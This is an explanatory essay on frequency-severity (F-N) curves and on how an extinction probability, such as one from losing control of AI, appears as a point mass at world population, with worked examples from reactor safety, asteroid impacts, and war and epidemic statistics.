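# Extinction and loss of control as point masses on frequency-severity plots

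## What a frequency-severity curve shows, and how a point mass appears on it

A frequency-severity curve shows how often accidents of different sizes happen. Safety engineers use it for chemical plants, dams, railways and nuclear reactors, where an accident might kill one person or a thousand. When severity is measured in deaths, they call the graph an F-N curve. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N, and the height of the curve, F(N), is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Regulators often draw a line on the same graph to mark the limit of the risk they will tolerate, and check whether the curve stays below it.

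For most hazards, the curve falls to the right because bigger accidents are rarer. Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI systems acting outside human control, whether briefly or irreversibly) may not fit that pattern. Some analysts expect it to kill either few people or nearly everyone, with little probability in between. Under this view, the graph has a concentration of probability at the far right, at or near the number of people alive. In the simplest version, all of that probability is assigned to human extinction, the death of everyone. It is then a point mass, which is a probability attached to one exact outcome instead of spread over a range.

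The shape of the graph matters for policy because people who work on AI risk have begun to borrow from safety engineering. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended that AI companies set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, as other industries do, and use them to inform decisions about building and releasing models. They thought the limits should not settle these decisions alone, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They said a limit could be one pair of likelihood and severity or several. A line on an F-N graph gives a pair for every possible death toll.

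### Reading the curve

F(N) is cumulative. An accident that kills 40 people counts towards F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(40), so the curve never rises as N grows. The frequency of events that kill exactly N people is F(N) − F(N+1), which is usually far smaller than F(N).

A textbook page, TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, builds a curve from two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 0.01 a year; the other kills 100 and has a probability of 0.001. A bar chart of the probability of each death toll has bars at 10 and 100, and a tall one at zero for the 98.9% of years in which nothing happens. The cumulative curve shows the probability of N or more deaths in a year. Its height is 0.011 from 1 death to 10, 0.001 from 11 to 100, and zero above 100. The height at N = 50 is 0.001, even though neither accident kills exactly 50 people, because the accident that kills 100 counts as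 "50 or more".

(Strictly, TU Delft's formula gives the chance of *more than* N deaths. The definition in the Irish Commission for Energy Regulation's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* is N *or more*, which is the usual one. Nobody designing a dike would care about a difference of one death. At the very end of the axis it decides whether an extinction event has any height at all.)

The sum of F(N) over all N is the expected number of deaths per year. An accident that kills k people adds its frequency to the first k values of F, so it adds k times its frequency to the sum, which is the expected number of deaths per year from that accident. In TU Delft's example, ten values of 0.011 and ninety of 0.001 add up to 0.2 deaths a year, the same as 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100.

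Both axes are usually logarithmic, meaning that equal distances stand for equal multiples, because the values cover such wide ranges. In the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *FN Curves for OWTF 2 at Year 2017*, a plot for a waste treatment facility, deaths run from 1 to 10,000 and frequencies from one in a hundred to one in a billion per year. On ordinary axes, such a curve would lie too close to the two edges of the graph to read. But logarithmic axes make it hard to judge expected deaths by eye, as London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* warns, because expected deaths are the area under the curve on ordinary axes. The Hong Kong plot prints the number of expected deaths beside each curve to help with this.

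### Origins in reactor safety

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, presented the forerunner of these graphs in 1967, in a paper on where to site reactors. Regulators at the time judged a reactor by whether its design could withstand a fixed set of accidents. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), Farmer found the choice of accidents arbitrary and wanted to consider the whole range of possible accidents, each with its probability and consequences.

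*L'aube du risque acceptable* (Mangeon, Foasso and Travadel, 2019) gives the axes of Farmer's graph as reactor-years and curies of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that escapes in reactor accidents. The graph did not show deaths. Its line was a limit for designers to meet, not a prediction of what reactors would do. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, the line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic axes, so a release ten times as large had to be about thirty times as rare. Wellock writes that Farmer bent the line because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers settled on a slope of −1, at which an accident ten times as large had to be ten times as rare.

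WASH-1400, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), measured severity in deaths. It put 100 nuclear plants on the same kind of graph as air crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and meteors, with an axis that ran to a million deaths. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study. American commercial reactors had never had an accident with a significant release, so his team could not estimate frequencies from past accidents. Instead, it used fault trees, which are diagrams that break an accident down into failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, and combined the failure rates of those parts. Critics attacked the study harshly, in part because of flawed calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks, and the Commission partly disowned it in 1979. The study regained its standing because it had identified safety weaknesses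 that led to the accident at Three Mile Island that same year.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the curve a general definition. They began with a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and an amount of damage. They sorted the list from mildest to worst, added up the likelihoods starting from the worst, and plotted the running total against damage, which produces a staircase. They then drew a smooth "risk curve" through the steps. They regarded the staircase as an approximation of a continuous curve because a scenario such as "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage.

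### Criterion lines and ALARP

The line that marks the limit of tolerable risk, the criterion line, usually has the form

C(N) = L / N^a

where L is its height at one death and a sets how steeply it falls. On logarithmic axes it is straight, with slope −a. At a = 1 every point on it has the same product of frequency and deaths, as Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines*. At a = 2 an event with ten times the deaths has to be a hundred times as rare, which engineers describe as risk aversion. A hazard fails the test if its curve rises above the line at any N.

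Many regulators use two lines. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), for instance, has an upper line at 0.001/N per year and a lower one at 0.00001/N. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

ALARP is a British idea, which the country's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explained to inspectors of major chemical sites in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn. An operator in the middle region must say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it hasn't done so. Expense is a good reason only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned ten as a possible ceiling for the ratio of cost to benefit, so an operator close to the intolerable region might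 have to spend some £16 million per death prevented. In the intolerable region, the operator must act almost regardless of cost. In the broadly acceptable region, following established good practice is normally enough.

Two hazards can both pass the test and still differ widely in expected deaths. Høj compares hazards that just touch a line with L = 0.01 and a = 1. If a hazard consists of one possible accident, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, whatever the size of that accident. If its curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths, the expected toll is 0.075 deaths a year, 7.5 times as many. Høj concludes that engineers should not use these lines to evaluate risk at all, and cites a 1997 paper in which Evans and Verlander call them incoherent.

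### A point mass at world population

Suppose extinction has a probability p per year, and the world population W is 8 billion. An event that kills everyone also kills at least one person, at least a thousand and at least a billion, so extinction adds p to F(N) at every N from 1 to W. This raises the whole curve by p.

On the left of the graph, where small accidents are common, the lift is too small to notice. Further right, where no other events contribute, the curve levels off at height p, stays flat as far as W, and then drops vertically. Past W, F is zero because no event can kill more people than there are. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the drop runs off the bottom of the graph.

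Suppose a technology's limited-harm events follow F(N) = 0.01/N per year, up to a maximum of 100,000 deaths, and the technology also has a probability p = 0.00001 per year of causing extinction.

| Deaths, N | Limited-harm events | Extinction | F(N) per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
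| 8 billion (W) | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| above W | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two components are equal at 1,000 deaths, and the curve begins to flatten around there, although the limited-harm events continue up to 100,000 deaths. At that size they contribute only 1% of the curve's height. Just beyond it, the curve drops from 0.0000101 to 0.00001, a step too small to see on logarithmic axes. Anyone using the graph to estimate where the limited-harm events end would probably guess too low.

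The two components' shares of expected deaths are very different from the space they take up on the graph. The limited-harm events contribute 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000), or about 0.12 deaths a year. The point mass contributes 0.00001 × 8 billion, or 80,000 deaths a year. This is more than 600,000 times as many, even though the point mass adds only a tenth of one percent to the curve's height at N = 1. Nine tenths of the 80,000 come from the part of the plateau between 800 million and 8 billion deaths, which takes up about a tenth of the graph's width.

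A graph that stops early leaves out nearly all of this. If the horizontal axis ended at 10,000 deaths, as it does in the Hong Kong plot, the example would look like an ordinary falling curve with an oddly flat tail. The drop at W would be almost six powers of ten beyond the right-hand edge. An engineer who added up F(N) over the visible part would get about 0.2 deaths a year.

The figure of 80,000 doesn't describe any year that could happen in the model. A year has no deaths, relatively few (at most 100,000 from a single event), or 8 billion. A technology that killed 80,000 people every year would have nearly the same expected toll, but nobody would regard the two as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident, and they wanted people to consider the whole curve.

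### Why the plateau misleads

A height of 0.00001 at N = 1,000,000 means the technology has a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing a million *or more* people. The common mistake is to read it as the chance of killing about a million. In the example, every event that kills at least a million people kills 8 billion, and the model contains no event with a death toll between 100,000 and W.

It is natural to misread the height at N as the frequency of events that kill about N people, because on an ordinary curve this does little harm. If F(N) = 0.01/N and the curve extends far beyond N, half of all events that kill at least N people kill fewer than 2N. The height at 1,000 deaths then mostly reflects events that kill a few thousand people, and people used to such curves learn to read it that way. But the frequency of events between two sizes is the amount by which the curve falls between them.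 On a plateau the curve doesn't fall, so there are no events near N, and the height there comes entirely from larger events.

Planners who get this wrong might waste money on emergency services able to cope with a million casualties, when the model includes no such disaster. A measure that prevented every limited-harm event would reduce F(1) from 0.01001 to 0.00001, which would look like a thousandfold improvement at the left-hand edge of the curve but leave the plateau unchanged.

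Smoothing can cause the same trouble. Kaplan and Garrick argued for it because each scenario stands for a range of slightly different outcomes. But extinction scenarios may differ in every other respect and still share one death toll, so the step at W is a real feature of the model. A smooth curve through it would start to bend down before 8 billion, and that slope would represent events nobody had listed, such as one that kills 3 billion people. If such events are possible, an analyst should estimate them and add them as separate scenarios rather than introduce them by smoothing.

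Kaplan and Garrick noted that, on logarithmic axes, a typical risk curve bends down towards a vertical line at the maximum possible damage, with its frequency falling towards zero as it nears the line. A curve with a point mass at that maximum is still at height p when it reaches the line.

### "Frequency" for an event that can happen only once

The vertical axis of an F-N curve gives events per year, not a probability between 0 and 1 (Charles Sturt University, *Societal fatality risk levels*). Events per year is a natural unit for train crashes. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) used 53 years of records to estimate the frequency of fatal collisions, derailments and overruns in 2019. The estimate was 0.17 a year, or roughly one every six years, and another decade of records will show whether it was accurate.

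Extinction would leave nobody to record it and can happen at most once, so a frequency of 0.00001 per year can't mean that humanity dies out about every 100,000 years.

Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by giving the two ideas separate names. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They defined the probability scale with a lottery. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, when about to draw from 1,000 numbered coupons, that the number will be 632 or lower. The same scale applies to one-time events for which no frequency data exist. On this reading, p = 0.00001 means being as confident of extinction this year as of drawing the one marked coupon from a basket of 100,000.

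They also allowed the curve itself to be read as showing frequencies, through a thought experiment in which the same course of action is taken a great many times and each scenario's occurrences are counted. For extinction, this would mean running a vast number of worlds in the same condition as this one for a year each, and finding everyone dead at the end in one out of every 100,000. The thought experiment is coherent, if a little strained, but nobody will ever run it.

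In calculations, a yearly probability can stand in for a frequency as long as it is small. If events arrive independently at a steady rate r per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−r). At r = 1 that is 0.63, well below the rate. At r = 0.01 the two differ by half a percent, and at r = 0.00001 by five parts in a million. Adding p to a column of ordinary accident frequencies therefore introduces negligible error in the example, though the error would matter if someone put the chance of extinction at 30% a year.

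The probability also has to be for a particular year, given that people are still alive when the year starts. If p = 0.00001 every year, the chance of extinction over a century is just under 0.1%, and multiplying p by the number of years is a good approximation. Over 100,000 years, multiplying gives one expected extinction, but the actual chance is about 63%. A danger concentrated in a few years, such as those just after a new technology arrives, has no steady annual rate. An F-N curve for it has to state which year it describes, because a long-run average would be too low for the dangerous years and too high for the others.

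A single height for the plateau also hides how uncertain the analyst is about the probability. One analyst may be confident that the yearly chance of extinction is close to one in 100,000. Another may be 99% sure that extinction is impossible and give 1% to the view that its yearly chance is one in 1,000. Both would plot p = 0.00001. Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a family of curves, each labelled with a level of confidence, which would show the second analyst's uncertainty. For trains, the curves move closer together as records accumulate, but the only record for extinction is that it has not happened yet, which is weak evidence about a new technology.

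Reactor safety had a milder version of the problem. Wellock reports that in the dispute over how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it should, General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while a consultant to the regulator's advisory committee thought one in 1,000 was entirely reasonable. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400 billion, even though engineers could test the equipment in a laboratory. Expected deaths from a point mass are proportional to p, so in the worked example an estimate of p ten times lower gives 8,000 expected deaths a year, and one ten times higher gives 800,000.

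## Asteroid impacts: how a smooth hazard ends in a point mass

Asteroid impacts have one of the best-measured frequencies of any hazard that could kill everyone, because astronomers can count the objects that might hit the Earth. Some people argue that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. The asteroid curve also shows that a hazard can have a point mass at world population without having two separate kinds of accident. The range of asteroid sizes is continuous and has no practical upper limit, but deaths can't exceed world population, so every impact large enough to kill everyone adds to the frequency at that one point.

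### From impact rates to deaths

NASA asked a panel of experts, its Science Definition Team, how far to extend the search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth. The panel's report, *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017), first estimates how many of these objects exist, including those that telescopes have missed. It estimates roughly how complete the catalogue is from the share of detections that are of known objects. By this estimate, 934 objects are wider than 1 km. Each has, on average, a 1.66 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year, so one of them should hit about every 650,000 years.

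An object's impact energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At the team's assumed density (2.5 grams per cubic centimetre) and average speed (18 km a second), a 10 km object weighs 1.3 trillion tonnes and releases about as much energy as 50 million megatons of TNT.

*Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017) outlines the model that converts energy into deaths. The model picks the asteroid's properties and impact location at random, simulates its breakup in the atmosphere, and calculates the areas that the blast and the heat would reach. It counts everyone inside the larger area as a casualty. It calculates separate tolls for tsunamis and for the worldwide cooling caused when a big impact throws dust into the upper atmosphere, then uses the largest of the three tolls. The team simulated nearly 60 million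 impacts.

| Diameter | Energy, megatons | Average time between impacts this size or larger | Mean casualties at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 | 16,000 years | 8,300 |
| 1 km | 50,000 | 650,000 years | 110 million |
| 2 km | 400,000 | 2.6 million years | 940 million |
| 5 km | 6 million | 30 million years | 3.2 billion |
| 10 km | 50 million | 150 million years | 4.8 billion |

Blast accounts for very little of the toll in the lower rows. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, gave a rule of thumb based on the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908: an explosion of Y megatons devastates about 10,000 × Y^(2/3) hectares. By this rule, the blast from a 10 km object would devastate less than 3% of the Earth's surface, and an object would have to be about 60 km wide for its blast to cover the planet. An impact with far less energy can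 harm the whole planet by putting dust into the stratosphere, which ruins harvests everywhere at once.

The usual round figure for a 10 km impact, the size that killed the dinosaurs, is one per 100 million years. Morrison and colleagues used this figure for such an impact, with rates based on craters on the Moon. The 2017 population table implies about four asteroids wider than 10 km, or one impact per 150 million years. NASA's earlier team, in its 2003 report, allowed for about one object wider than 9 km with an orbit that passes close to the Earth's, which gives one impact in a little over 100 million years. These estimates agree well, given how few objects they rest on.

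### What the cap on deaths does

The geometry of faults and the strength of rock limit how large an earthquake can be. Morrison and colleagues pointed out that impacts have no comparable limit. Some comets are more than 100 km wide, although none of that size is now on an orbit near the Earth.

Suppose, for simplicity, that deaths rise in proportion to energy and that a 10 km object releases just enough energy to kill all 8 billion people. Objects at least that large hit 10 times per billion years, the round figure above. For other sizes, suppose the rate of impacts by objects of diameter D or larger scales as D^(−2.354), the exponent NASA's 2003 team adopted.

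| Diameter | Impacts this size or larger, per billion years | Deaths if there were no limit | Deaths with 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 51 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 8 km | 17 | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 10 km | 10 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 15 km | 3.9 | 27 billion | 8 billion |
| 20 km | 2.0 | 64 billion | 8 billion |

Objects between 10 and 15 km wide hit Earth 6.1 times per billion years, those between 15 and 20 km 1.9 times, and larger ones twice. If the population were unlimited, these impacts would be spread along the axis beyond 8 billion deaths. With a population of 8 billion, they all have the same death toll, and their rates add up to a point mass of 10 per billion years, or p = 0.00000001 per year. The death toll is N = min(W, g(D)), where W is the world population and g(D) is the toll that an object of diameter D would cause if the population were unlimited.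 The height of the point mass is the rate of impacts at or above the smallest diameter that kills everyone.

Because F(N) is cumulative, the cap does not change the curve to the left of W. On logarithmic axes, the curve falls in a straight line until it reaches W at a height of 10 per billion years, then drops vertically.

The curve has no plateau before the drop. It falls from 17 to 10 between 4.1 billion and 8 billion deaths, because objects between 8 and 10 km wide cause tolls in that range. Someone who looked for a flat stretch as the sign of a point mass would miss this one. The sign is that the curve is still above zero when it reaches W.

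### The global-effects threshold

The real curve is less regular, because the toll climbs steeply once an impact is large enough to affect the global climate. Clark Chapman and David Morrison centred their 1994 assessment in *Nature* on this threshold. NASA later endorsed its main conclusion, that most of the danger comes from asteroids roughly 2 km wide or larger.

In the companion chapter with Slovic, they defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and assumed 1.5 billion deaths. Most ecosystems would survive such an impact, but a temperature drop of a few degrees over many months would cut harvests around the world, and few countries store a year's food. They put the threshold for a global catastrophe at 500,000 megatons, but thought the true threshold could be ten times higher or lower. Impacts above 500,000 megatons happen about once in 500,000 years.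 For a land impact of a million megatons, they expected the blast to kill about 20 million people and the cooling to kill 1.5 billion.

A jump that large does create a plateau, but in the middle of the curve. NASA's 2003 team tabulated how often the blast from land impacts would kill more than a given number of people. It put tolls above 10 million at once in 1.6 million years and tolls above 100 million at once in 90 million years, a drop of nearly sixtyfold. The table left out tsunamis and climate effects. Elsewhere in the report, the team cited an estimate that a global catastrophe killing a billion or more people happens about once per million years. Adding those catastrophes to the table raises the rate of tolls above 100 million about ninetyfold. The curve then falls by less than half between 10 million and 100 million deaths and stays nearly flat from there to a billion.

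Impacts near the threshold also account for most of the expected deaths. Morrison and colleagues calculated that they cause an average of a few thousand deaths a year, while impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs cause only about 50. The second figure assumes that such an impact kills the whole population, which they took to be 5 billion, once per 100 million years. With 8 billion people it would be 80. Extinction makes up a few percent of the expected deaths from asteroids, compared with nearly all of them in the worked example of a technology with a point mass. The share is small for asteroids because 1.6 km asteroids hit about a hundred times as often as 10 km ones and still kill about an eighth as many people.

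Stokes and colleagues replaced the jump with a gradual rise. In their model, climate deaths begin above 40,000 megatons. The central estimate is 30% of humanity killed at 1 million megatons, and it rises by about ten percentage points each time the energy doubles, reaching 60% at 10 million and 80% at 40 million. Each central estimate is the peak of a triangular distribution that falls to zero at a stated minimum and maximum. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) still divides impacts into local and global.

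### How the published curves end

In *Asteroid Risk Assessment*, Reinhardt, Chen and colleagues (2016) argued that average death tolls are of little use for events this rare and destructive, and that analysts should publish the whole distribution. Their model, Project Fox, produces a curve for deaths from blast, heat and other direct effects over the next 100 years. The curve deliberately excludes deaths from climate effects, so its right-hand end is incomplete. For those effects, the model gives a separate probability of a "cataclysm".

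Adding the cataclysm probability to the plot as a point mass at W would be a serious mistake, because it would count many impacts as extinctions when they would kill far fewer people. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Asteroid Impact Risk Mitigation Programs*, Reinhardt, Daniels and Paté-Cornell (2014) define a cataclysm as an impact that *could* have global effects, because it releases more than 200 megatons and throws up more than a set mass of debris. Most of the cataclysm probability in their model came from objects between 300 m and 1 km wide. In the simulations by Stokes and colleagues, a 300 m object causes about 200,000 casualties on average.

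Stokes and colleagues published a single curve for all causes of death, and their method implies a bend at the right-hand end rather than a drop. For a 40-million-megaton impact, they use a triangular distribution for the share of humanity killed, running from 60% to 100% with a peak at 80%. This gives a 1 in 800 chance that more than 99% die, but zero chance that exactly 100% die, because the distribution has no point mass at 100%.

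The missing point mass comes from a modelling choice, not from evidence that somebody would survive. At 80 million megatons, the pattern of the earlier rows would give a triangular distribution with a minimum of 70%, a peak of 90% and a maximum of 110%. The team set the maximum at 100%, which again leaves no point mass. If they had kept the maximum at 110% and counted every result above 100% as the death of everyone, one in eight of these impacts would have had a death toll of exactly W.

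The curve also leaves out objects larger than 10 km. The team estimates that there are about four near-Earth asteroids of that size, as many as there are between 6.3 and 10 km. The best-known casualty curve therefore omits the impacts most likely to kill everyone.

### Everyone, or nearly everyone

Morrison and colleagues wrote that an impact like the dinosaur killer would kill "nearly everyone" and might lead to human extinction. The dinosaur killer probably darkened the whole planet for many months. According to Newberry (2021), in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, it also wiped out around 75% of species, so about a quarter survived without stored food or technology. Neither fact settles whether a few thousand people could survive the darkness. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, surveyed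 the literature and found that it concentrates on physical and environmental effects, although researchers recognise the human consequences as a major uncertainty. The percentages in the 2017 model rise in round steps of ten, so they look more like judgement than calculation.

The height of the point mass depends heavily on how large an object must be to kill everyone. If every object of 10 km or more does so, the height is 10 per billion years. If instead the minimum in the 2017 model keeps rising by ten percentage points per doubling of energy, it reaches 100% at about 640 million megatons, or an object 23 km wide. The rate of such impacts in the simple example is 1.4 per billion years. If only a 100 km object would be certain to leave no survivors, the point mass almost vanishes. *Calculating the probability of a giant asteroid impacting our Planet* (2022) reports that a paper in the journal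 *Futures* puts the chance of such an impact at 2.2 in a trillion per century, about 450,000 times lower than the figure for 10 km.

The impacts that leave survivors appear just below W, where they form a very steep slope. If a 10 km asteroid left 80 million people alive out of 8 billion, the toll would be 7.92 billion. On a logarithmic axis 20 cm long, running from one death to 10 billion, that toll would be less than a tenth of a millimetre from 8 billion, and expected deaths would differ by 1%. The slope and a true point mass are therefore interchangeable for most uses of an F-N curve, but not for determining whether humanity would continue. Plotting the number of survivors instead of the number of deaths would make the difference visible.

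### The rate for the coming year

These rates are averages over millions of years. Astronomers can estimate the near-term risk more precisely because they have found nearly all the large asteroids and can calculate their paths. Stokes and colleagues projected that only about 1% of asteroids between 8 and 10 km wide would remain undiscovered by 2023. Treating the known ones as harmless, they lowered the estimated impact rate for that size range from 3.4 per billion years to 0.034, and the expected casualties from all asteroids from about 2,500 a year to about 180. The left of their curve barely changed because most small asteroids are still undiscovered.

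The remaining hazard comes from comets. Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun and arrive from far beyond the planets. One discovered at Jupiter's distance could reach the Earth's orbit in nine months. NASA's 2003 team thought long-period comets made up only about 1% of the total impact threat but possibly most of the extinction-level impacts. Morrison and colleagues put the chance that a large comet causes human extinction at less than one in 100 million per year. Most of the point mass on a curve for the coming year would therefore come from comets, because no survey can yet catalogue them in advance.

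## War and pandemic deaths: curves that approach world population without a point mass

Wars and epidemics have killed tens of millions of people at a time, and historians have recorded enough death tolls for statisticians to fit curves to them. The result is usually a smooth curve that falls all the way to the right-hand edge of the plot. If the worst disasters in recorded history follow a smooth curve, deaths from losing control of AI might too, and this is the strongest alternative to drawing AI risk with a point mass.

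### Power laws that run past world population

The most common candidate is a power law, in which F(N) is proportional to 1/N^α. Like a criterion line, it is straight on logarithmic axes, with slope −α.

A power law fitted to war deaths has no maximum death toll. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo discusses a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to combatant deaths. Under this power law, any one war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. These two figures imply a slope of about −0.5 on log-log axes, so about 70% of the 3 in 10,000 chance comes from wars that kill more than 16 billion people, twice as many as are alive.

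A slope this shallow also implies that the expected toll of a single war is infinite, which is impossible. This happens because the sum of F(N) grows without limit when α is 1 or less.

### The Cirillo-Taleb transformation

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked for a way to keep the heavy tail without the impossible tolls. They stretch the scale of deaths until the upper limit is infinitely far away, fit a curve to the stretched values, and convert the result back. If Y is the death toll, H the world population and L the smallest toll in the analysis, the stretched toll is

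Z = L − H ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

and the conversion back is

Y = H − (H − L) e^((L − Z)/H)

Small tolls barely move. As Y approaches H, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches zero and Z goes to infinity.

For stretched tolls above a threshold u, they use a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values:

P(Z ≥ z) = (1 + ξ(z − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with slope −1/ξ, and when ξ is 1 or more, the mean of Z is infinite. The mean of Y is still finite because Y can't exceed H. This finite mean is called the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data.

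Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to wars and then, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), to epidemics. The war tolls in the table are scaled up to the 2015 world population.

| | Wars | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 565 with more than 3,000 deaths, AD 1–2015 | 72 with more than 1,000 deaths, 429 BC–2020 |
| Threshold | 145,000 deaths | 200,000 deaths |
| ξ (standard error) | 1.59 (0.13) | 1.62 (0.52) |
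| Slope of the far tail | −0.63 | −0.62 |
| Average recorded toll above the threshold | 17.7 million | 13.9 million |
| Shadow mean above the threshold | 36.9 million | 20.1 million |

Many of the tolls are little better than guesses, but ξ stayed above 1 in all ten thousand simulations that altered every epidemic toll at random by up to 20%. For wars, ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples that dropped up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random.

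The epidemic estimates, with β = 1.17 million and H set to 8 billion, show the effect of the stretching. The last two columns give the chance that an epidemic with more than 200,000 deaths kills at least the number in the first column.

| Deaths, Y | Stretched toll, Z | Same curve without stretching | Cirillo-Taleb method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 80.4 million | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| 800 million | 843 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
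| 4 billion | 5.5 billion | 0.49% | 0.40% |
| 7.92 billion | 36.8 billion | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| 8 billion minus one | 182 billion | 0.32% | 0.046% |
| 8 billion | infinite | 0.32% | 0 |

The Black Death has the largest toll in the epidemic data, at 137.5 million deaths, which the formula raises to 138.7 million. All the recorded tolls are therefore in the part of the scale where the formula's stretching makes almost no difference.

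### Why the method gives no point mass

The zero in the bottom row is an assumption. The formula maps the death of everyone to infinity, and the distribution fitted to Z assigns zero probability to infinity. The method would produce the same zero for any set of death tolls, so that zero is not evidence against a point mass.

Applying the cap used for asteroids to the same fit would produce a point mass. Without stretching, the curve gives each epidemic above the threshold a 0.32% chance of killing 8 billion people or more. Capping those tolls at 8 billion would place the whole 0.32% at that value. There were 25 epidemics above the threshold in about 2,450 years, so p would be roughly 0.00003 per year. The Cirillo-Taleb method instead spreads the 0.32% over tolls between 5.1 billion and 8 billion. Recorded epidemics can't be used to choose between the two methods, because the largest killed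 less than a fiftieth of 8 billion people.

The shape of the curve near H also depends on the choice of formula. With the logarithm, the method gives a 0.046% chance that at most one person survives, which is nearly a point mass already. Another formula that sends H to infinity, Z = HY/(H − Y), would change the Black Death's transformed toll to 139.9 million, a shift far smaller than the uncertainty in the toll itself. With the same ξ and β, the chance of at most one survivor would then be about 2.5 in a billion, nearly 200,000 times lower.

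Cirillo and Taleb wrote that humanity now has the technology to kill everyone in a war, "finally touching that value H we have not touched so far". Their curve has no point mass at H, the world population, so it gives that event zero probability. The curve should be used for averages such as the shadow mean, which hardly depend on the limit. Raising H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the shadow mean for wars only from 36.9 million to 40.4 million.

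Even the heavy tail is open to dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution to the same 72 epidemics. A log-normal is a bell curve in the logarithm of deaths, and its slope on a frequency-severity plot keeps getting steeper. It fitted well, and simulated data drawn from it passed the same graphical tests for a power law as the real data. A power law did about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics. Corral's curve puts about 1 in 2,900 epidemics above 8 billion deaths, compared with about 1 in 900 for the unstretched curve in the table. It still extends past world population, so it would need its own correction.

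Grilo found a more extreme case in data on combatant deaths per year. According to the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction?*, the best-fitting power law explained 99.7% of the variation and implied a 0.0122% yearly chance of extinction, while a generalised Pareto distribution explained 99.8% and implied exactly zero. That difference in fit is too small to determine whether extinction is possible.

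### Steinhardt's count of past catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 disasters have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics.

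For disasters that kill more than 1% of humanity, frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share killed. Disasters that kill 10% happen about 0.002 times a year, or once in five centuries. The relationship does not hold below 1%, and the observed frequency at 0.1% is 0.08 a year, less than half the predicted value. Steinhardt suggested that historians might have missed smaller disasters, or that the true curve might be log-normal.

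He did not extend the line to r = 100%, which would give an extinction rate of 0.0002 a year, or one in 5,000 years. At that rate, humanity would have had about a one in three chance of dying out since the year 1, and almost no chance of surviving the roughly 300,000 years the species has existed. The line must therefore have been much steeper near 100%, at least for most of that time. Early humans lived in scattered groups that no war or epidemic could reach all at once, so their survival is weaker evidence about the risk to a connected world with nuclear weapons.

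Steinhardt also looked at the extinction of other species, a record that does include total losses. The fossil record shows about one extinction per species per million years, which would put p at 0.000001 a year, 200 times lower than the extrapolation. But the extinction rate has varied widely, and the long-run average became a poor guide once one unusually capable species arrived. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% at the normal rate, and the evidence points to humans as the main cause.

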